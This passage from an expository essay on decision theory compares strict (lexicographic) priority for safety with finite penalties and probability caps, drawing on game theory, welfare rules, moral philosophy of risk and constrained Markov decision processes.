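Under the same test, equilibria in which players randomise are at risk. Players randomise only between actions that are equally good for them on the first priority, so the second priority can break the tie. An equilibrium in which both players randomise survives only if those actions also tie on the second priority. If each player instead has one action that is strictly best on the first priority, no second-priority payoff can disturb the equilibrium.

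In a finite game, a lexicographic equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the penalised game for every large enough M, because each player has only finitely many actions to switch to and a single M can make all those switches unattractive. Conversely, a pair of strategies that remains an equilibrium of the penalised game however large M becomes is also a lexicographic equilibrium. Matching pennies doesn't meet this condition, because the column player's equilibrium strategy changes with every increase in M. The limit of these changing equilibria always passes the first part of Lahiri's test, because the scores divided by M converge to the first-priority payoffs, but it may fail the second part.

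Lexicographic beliefs don't cause this problem. Blume and colleagues define an equilibrium for players with ordinary payoffs who break ties using secondary theories of their opponents' behaviour. They prove that the strategies in these equilibria are exactly those of ordinary equilibria, so every finite game has such an equilibrium. Lexicographic payoffs can remove an equilibrium because they force a player to break ties in a particular way, whereas with lexicographic beliefs some secondary theory always supports the strategies of an ordinary equilibrium.

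### More than two priorities

With three criteria, even a single decision-maker's best choice can converge, as the penalties grow, to a choice that is not lexicographically best. Suppose a firm chooses a risk r and a plant size x between 0 and 1. It wants first to minimise risk, then to maximise profit, which is x√r, and then to minimise pollution, which is x/8. The lexicographically best choice has no risk. Profit is then zero for any plant size, so the firm minimises pollution by building nothing.

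Now give risk a weight of M², profit a weight of M and pollution a weight of 1. The score is

Mx√r − M²r − x/8

For a plant of size x, the best risk is x²/(4M²), and the score is then x²/4 − x/8. This is zero if the firm builds nothing and 1/8 if it builds the largest plant, so the largest plant is best at every M above 1. As M grows, the risk and the profit both converge to zero, as they should, but the plant stays at full size because a tiny departure from the first priority adds enough to the score through the second to outweigh the third. Raising the weight on risk to M³ fixes the problem in this example, because the combined score from risk and profit then shrinks to zero.

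Rules that give priority to whoever is worst off show a similar pattern. The leximin rule compares two options by their lowest payoff, then by their second lowest, and so on. One way to approximate it is to choose the option with the lowest exponential loss, which is the sum of e⁻ᶜˣ over everyone's payoff x. The number c measures aversion to inequality, and the people with the lowest payoffs contribute the largest terms.

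Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, illustrate the leximin rule with three options for three people.

| Payoffs | Loss if c = 0.1 | Loss if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 4 | 2.096 | 0.160 |
| 2, 6, 3 | 2.108 | 0.188 |
| 8, 7, 1 | 1.851 | 0.369 |

When c is 0.1, the last option has the lowest loss because its total is much higher. When c is 1, the first option has the lowest loss. It is also the leximin choice, because its lowest payoff ties for the highest and its second lowest is 4 instead of 3.

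With infinitely many options, convergence depends on the shape of the set. The usual way to find the leximin choice is to maximise the smallest payoff, then the second smallest without lowering the smallest, and so on. Abernethy and colleagues call a set stable if tiny errors in these steps can't cause a large error in the result. They prove that the choice with the lowest exponential loss converges to the leximin choice on every stable set. They also prove that all sets with flat sides and finitely many corners are stable.

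Some sets with curved boundaries are not stable. Abernethy and colleagues construct a set on which even the exact minimiser of the loss stays a fixed distance from the leximin choice for all large c. The two smallest payoffs always converge quickly, falling short by at most roughly log(n)/c for n people, but the others can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when the set of options is a single line segment.

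## Finite prices, safety thresholds and constraints

If safety varies continuously, a real-valued score that responds to payoffs at every safety level cannot put safety strictly first. One alternative is to put a finite price on failure. This treats risks consistently, but it means that a large enough payoff can justify a small risk of any failure, however terrible. Another is to cap the probability of failure and maximise payoff within the cap. Caps can allow two actions separately but forbid them together, and they sometimes require the decision-maker to randomise.

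### What a finite price implies

The penalty score u − M(1 − s) with a fixed M satisfies all four axioms of expected utility. If M is one million, A (0.990, 10) beats B (0.989, 1000), but A loses to any strategy that is as safe as B and has a payoff above 1,010. If M is one billion, that strategy needs a payoff above 1,000,010 to beat A.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, applies the same rule to moral reasons. If a harm that is certain to happen counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of that harm counts with weight p × W. So if it takes a billion small benefits to outweigh a certain death, it takes a thousand to outweigh a one-in-a-million risk of death. Huemer notes that justice and individual rights can still be important enough on this view that only extreme circumstances outweigh them.

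A finite penalty for failure can still rule out strategies that are certain to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person is worth −1000. Someone with these utilities would never choose an act that was certain to kill an innocent person, but would accept an almost 10% risk of killing one to save enough people.

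The drawback is that benefits near the upper limit hardly count. If saving a hundred lives is already worth 99, this person would rather save those hundred for certain than take a 98% chance of saving everyone on Earth.

### The case against strict priority

Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, even though they might kill someone on the way. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) puts the chance of a death at about one in ten million. If avoiding deaths has strict priority over relieving headaches, the drive is wrong, and would still be wrong if it relieved a million headaches.

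Huemer asks what someone who gives one good strict priority over another should do when they are unsure of obtaining it. One answer is that any chance of obtaining it is enough for the priority to apply. Suppose, as the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested, that the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, outweigh any quantity of lesser goods. Then all charitable money should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living, because training almost anyone as an artist has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece. A second answer is that the priority applies only when the outcome is certain, but then it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining answer is that the priority applies above some threshold probability short of certainty, which has problems of its own.

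Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, applies a similar objection to public policy. Suppose a government regards 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, and puts avoiding catastrophes strictly first. Its health advisers all agree that there would be at most 9,999 patients without a lockdown, so the government decides that the economic gain justifies staying open. Then its least trusted expert joins the discussion and predicts 10,000. This expert has some chance of being right, so no economic gain can now justify staying open.

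The first problem here is that a barely credible prediction decides the matter, which follows directly from strict priority. The second is that one extra patient makes an enormous difference, which happens only because the harm comes in degrees and the government has to draw a line somewhere. Stefánsson argues that making the line vague doesn't help, because the rule then either allows cycles of choices or leaves no permissible option. He accepts that extinction may be different, since almost going extinct may differ in kind from going extinct.

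### Replies in defence of priority

Strict priority violates the continuity axiom, but Russell doubts that this makes it irrational. He thinks the arguments for continuity are much weaker than those for independence and suggests that the axiom may be only a convenient technical simplification.

Some defenders justify lexicographic rules on practical grounds, without claiming that safety is literally worth more than any payoff. Stefánsson quotes Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, who argue that people sometimes have to act when probabilities and utilities are too vague for an ordinary calculation. A lexicographic rule then gives a simple reason for taking precautions, and it may work better in practice than a model that demands precise numbers. But applying the rule still requires judging which option has the lower risk of catastrophe. If a lockdown might itself cause a catastrophe, the probabilities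 may be too vague for that judgment too.

Immanuel Kant's ethics offers a more principled defence. Kant held that things have a price, meaning that something of equal value can replace them, whereas persons have a dignity that nothing can replace. A finite M for someone's death seems to give that person a price. Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, ask how anyone can respect this distinction when they don't know what their actions will lead to. Many ordinary decisions bring material benefits at some risk to people. They propose a notion of morally insignificant risk, meant to let people make such decisions without abandoning the distinction.

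Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, groups this proposal with others on which people should ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. These proposals would permit the drive to the pharmacy without setting an exchange rate between deaths and headaches, but they need a rule for which risks are small enough to ignore.

### Which risks to ignore

Smith shows that the result of the obvious test, a probability threshold, can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in five million, and someone gives a friend a painkiller picked at random from a pile of ten million pills. If one pill is poisoned, the risk is one in ten million, so they can ignore it.

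If ten pills are poisoned, the risk of poisoning is one in a million, which is above the threshold. But if the person counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a risk of one in ten million, which is low enough to ignore, so the person can ignore all ten. And if every pill in the pile counts as a separate outcome, the person can ignore everything that might happen.

Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation. If a sober driver with a well-maintained car has a fatal crash on a short drive, there must be some explanation, such as a sudden loss of consciousness. Picking a poisoned pill at random needs no such explanation, whichever poisoned pill it is. So the person can ignore the crash but not the poisoning, and dividing the poisoning into ten outcomes makes no difference.

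This test can treat equal probabilities very differently. A one-in-ten-million risk of death is negligible if it comes from driving but decisive if it comes from a random pill. Someone who puts lives strictly first therefore could not hand over the pill, however many headaches it would cure.

The test also doesn't account for how risks add up. On Smith's account, an outcome that can happen in several ways is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. A death somewhere in 100 million short drives is therefore just as abnormal as a death on one of them, so a planner could ignore it even though the expected number of deaths is ten.

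### Roy's rule and caps on risk

Roy's safety-first rule of 1952 tells investors to minimise the chance that their return falls below a level they consider disastrous. Investors rarely know this chance exactly, so Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only the average return m and its standard deviation σ. If the disaster level d is below m, the chance of disaster is at most

σ²/(m − d)²

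The investor therefore chooses the portfolio with the highest (m − d)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the average return and the disaster level.

Suppose one portfolio has an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 5%, and another has an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 16%. If disaster means losing money, d is zero and the ratios are 2 and 1.25, so the investor chooses the first. If disaster means earning less than 6%, d is 6% and the ratios are 0.8 and 0.875, so the investor chooses the second.

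Roy's rule uses safety alone as the score. A higher average return helps only by making disaster less likely, and the rule doesn't use payoffs even to break ties. In 1955 the economist Lester Telser gave payoffs a larger role. His investor caps the chance of disaster and picks the portfolio with the highest expected return among those that meet the cap. With a cap of 1%, only A and C (0.990, 12) are allowed, and C is best. Raising the cap to 1.1% also allows B, which is then best.

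A cap can also produce a complete ranking, in which strategies that exceed it rank by safety and all the others rank above them by payoff. If payoffs are never negative, this ranking has a real-valued score:

- V = s for strategies with safety below 0.99
- V = 1 + u/(1 + u) for strategies with safety of at least 0.99

This score responds to payoffs at uncountably many safety levels, which no score that puts safety strictly first can do. However, increasing safety beyond 0.99 does not raise the score.

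Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function usually can't express such a ranking. By their earlier theorem, the reward would have to be a weighted sum of the two original rewards. But the ranking uses only the first reward to compare policies that fall short of the threshold, so the second would need a weight of zero, and only the second to compare policies that meet it, so the first would need a weight of zero. The exceptions are problems in which the two rewards rank all policies identically, or in which either every policy or no policy meets the threshold.

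### Risks that add up

According to the encyclopedia, any particular cap seems arbitrary, since it is hard to say why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. Choosing M also requires judgement, but a slightly different M changes only close decisions. Raising the cap from 1% to 1.1%, by contrast, changed the best payoff from 12 to 1,000.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises a deeper objection. In their example, two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop a skier is to shoot them. Suppose killing a would-be murderer to save others is permissible, but killing someone who endangers them unknowingly is absolutely forbidden. Nobody can be sure which kind of person either skier is.

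Let the cap on the risk of killing an innocent person be 1%, and let each skier independently have a 0.9% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is within the cap. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.991² = 0.0179

This is 1.79%, so shooting both is forbidden.

If the cap applied to each shot separately, permission to shoot would depend on the number of bullets, and it is hard to believe that this number matters. Two separate shots would be allowed, but a single bullet that could stop both skiers would carry the whole 1.79% risk and be forbidden. Judging acts separately also allows people to take almost any risk by splitting it up. A hundred independent acts with a risk of 0.9% each all pass the cap, but together they have about a 60% chance of causing at least one failure.

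A better reply applies the cap to complete strategies. The cap then forbids shooting both skiers, however many bullets it takes, but allows shooting one. Whether someone may shoot the second skier therefore depends on whether they have already shot the first.

Huemer argues that this reply fails for large institutions. Suppose each person the courts convict has a 0.001% chance of being innocent, a thousandth of the cap. A million convictions will then include ten innocent people on average, and the probability of at least one is above 99.99%. The cap would therefore rule out almost any criminal justice system for a large society. If each juror had a separate cap instead, the standard of proof in a trial would depend on which juries the jurors had previously served on.

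Another reply, from Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, is to cap the risk to each individual. The two skiers are different people, so shooting both is permissible. Huemer responds with a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent or by programming a computer to destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. A cap of 10% per person forbids the first option but allows the second, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying.

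Capping the total risk is easier to defend when the failure can happen only once, as with bankruptcy or extinction. Huemer's courts commit many separate wrongs, and it seems odd to forbid the whole system because at least one wrong is almost inevitable. With a single permanent failure, the total risk is the probability that it ever happens, which is what the decision-maker wants to limit. Even then, a 1% cap has the strange consequence that someone who took a 0.9% risk years ago and came to no harm can now take almost no further risk.

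### Randomising to meet a cap

A cap, like slack, can make randomising worthwhile. Suppose the cap is 1%, and the only two strategies are

- P, with a risk of 0.5% and a payoff of 10
- Q, with a risk of 2% and a payoff of 40

Q's risk exceeds the cap, but playing Q one third of the time gives a risk of exactly 1% and a payoff of 20. This is the best mixture, because playing Q more often would exceed the cap and playing it less often would lower the payoff.

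The mixture meets the cap only before the decision-maker randomises. If they roll a die and it selects Q, they know they are about to take a 2% risk. If the cap also has to hold at that point, only P is allowed and the payoff falls to 10.

No penalty on risk makes this mixture the only best choice. With a penalty of 20 per percentage point, P scores 10 − 10 = 0 and Q scores 40 − 40 = 0, so every mixture of them also scores 0. With any lower penalty Q alone is best, and with any higher penalty P alone is best. The figure of 20 is still useful because it measures the payoff gained by relaxing the cap. Raising the cap by a tenth of a percentage point would increase the payoff by 2, and a decision-maker who thinks this is worth the risk should raise it.

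In a constrained Markov decision process, the policy has to keep some expected total, such as the probability of failure, within a limit. The best policy may need to be randomised for the same reason, and it may also depend on where the process starts.

Suppose that in one state the agent can choose a safe action, which has a payoff of 0, or a risky one, which adds a 1% risk of failure and has an expected payoff of 10. If the process starts in that state, the agent can take the risky action every time under a 1% cap on the total risk of failure. If the agent first has to pass through a stage with an unavoidable risk of 0.5%, it can take the risky action only about half the time. The state and its actions are the same in both cases, so no policy based only on the current state can be best for both starting points.

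A penalty score doesn't have this problem. Wherever the process started, the risky action scores higher than the safe one if M is below 1,000 and lower if M is above 1,000. Under strict priority, the safe action is always better.

Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms. Constrained problems violate both independence and continuity, whereas lexicographic problems violate only continuity. For example, P ranks above Q because Q exceeds the cap. But if each is mixed equally with a strategy that has zero risk and zero payoff, P's mixture has a risk of 0.25% and a payoff of 5, while Q's has a risk of 1% and a payoff of 20. Both mixtures meet the cap, so Q's ranks higher on payoff, and this reversal violates independence.

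Continuity fails as it does under strict priority, because with a cap of exactly 1%, a mixture of C and B exceeds the cap however small the chance of B.

### Comparing paths through an unsafe region

Shakerinava and colleagues also apply penalties and constraints to their problem of finding a short path to a target beyond an unsafe region. The lexicographic solution goes around the region, while their penalty solution takes a shorter path through it. A constraint can produce either path, depending on how much of the path it allows inside the region. With a limit of zero, it agrees with the lexicographic ordering.

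The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose the unsafe region is a circle of radius 1, the start and target are at opposite ends of a diameter, and a path along the edge counts as safe. The straight path is 2 units long and lies entirely inside the region, and the path around the edge is about 3.14 units long.

| Method | Length inside the region | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 per unit inside | 2 | 2 |
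| Penalty of 0.6 per unit inside | 0 | 3.14 |
| At most 1 unit inside | 1 | 3.09 |
| Nothing inside | 0 | 3.14 |
| Lexicographic | 0 | 3.14 |

Any penalty above π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, gives the same path as the lexicographic ordering, and any lower penalty gives the straight path across. At exactly π/2 − 1, these two paths tie and every path between them scores worse, so no penalty selects the compromise with 1 unit inside. A constraint can select it, although it is only 0.05 units shorter than the completely safe path.

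A limit of zero and the lexicographic ordering give the same result here only because a safe path exists. If the unsafe region completely surrounded the target, no path would satisfy a limit of zero. Under the lexicographic ordering, the best paths would still be the shortest of those with the least distance inside the region.
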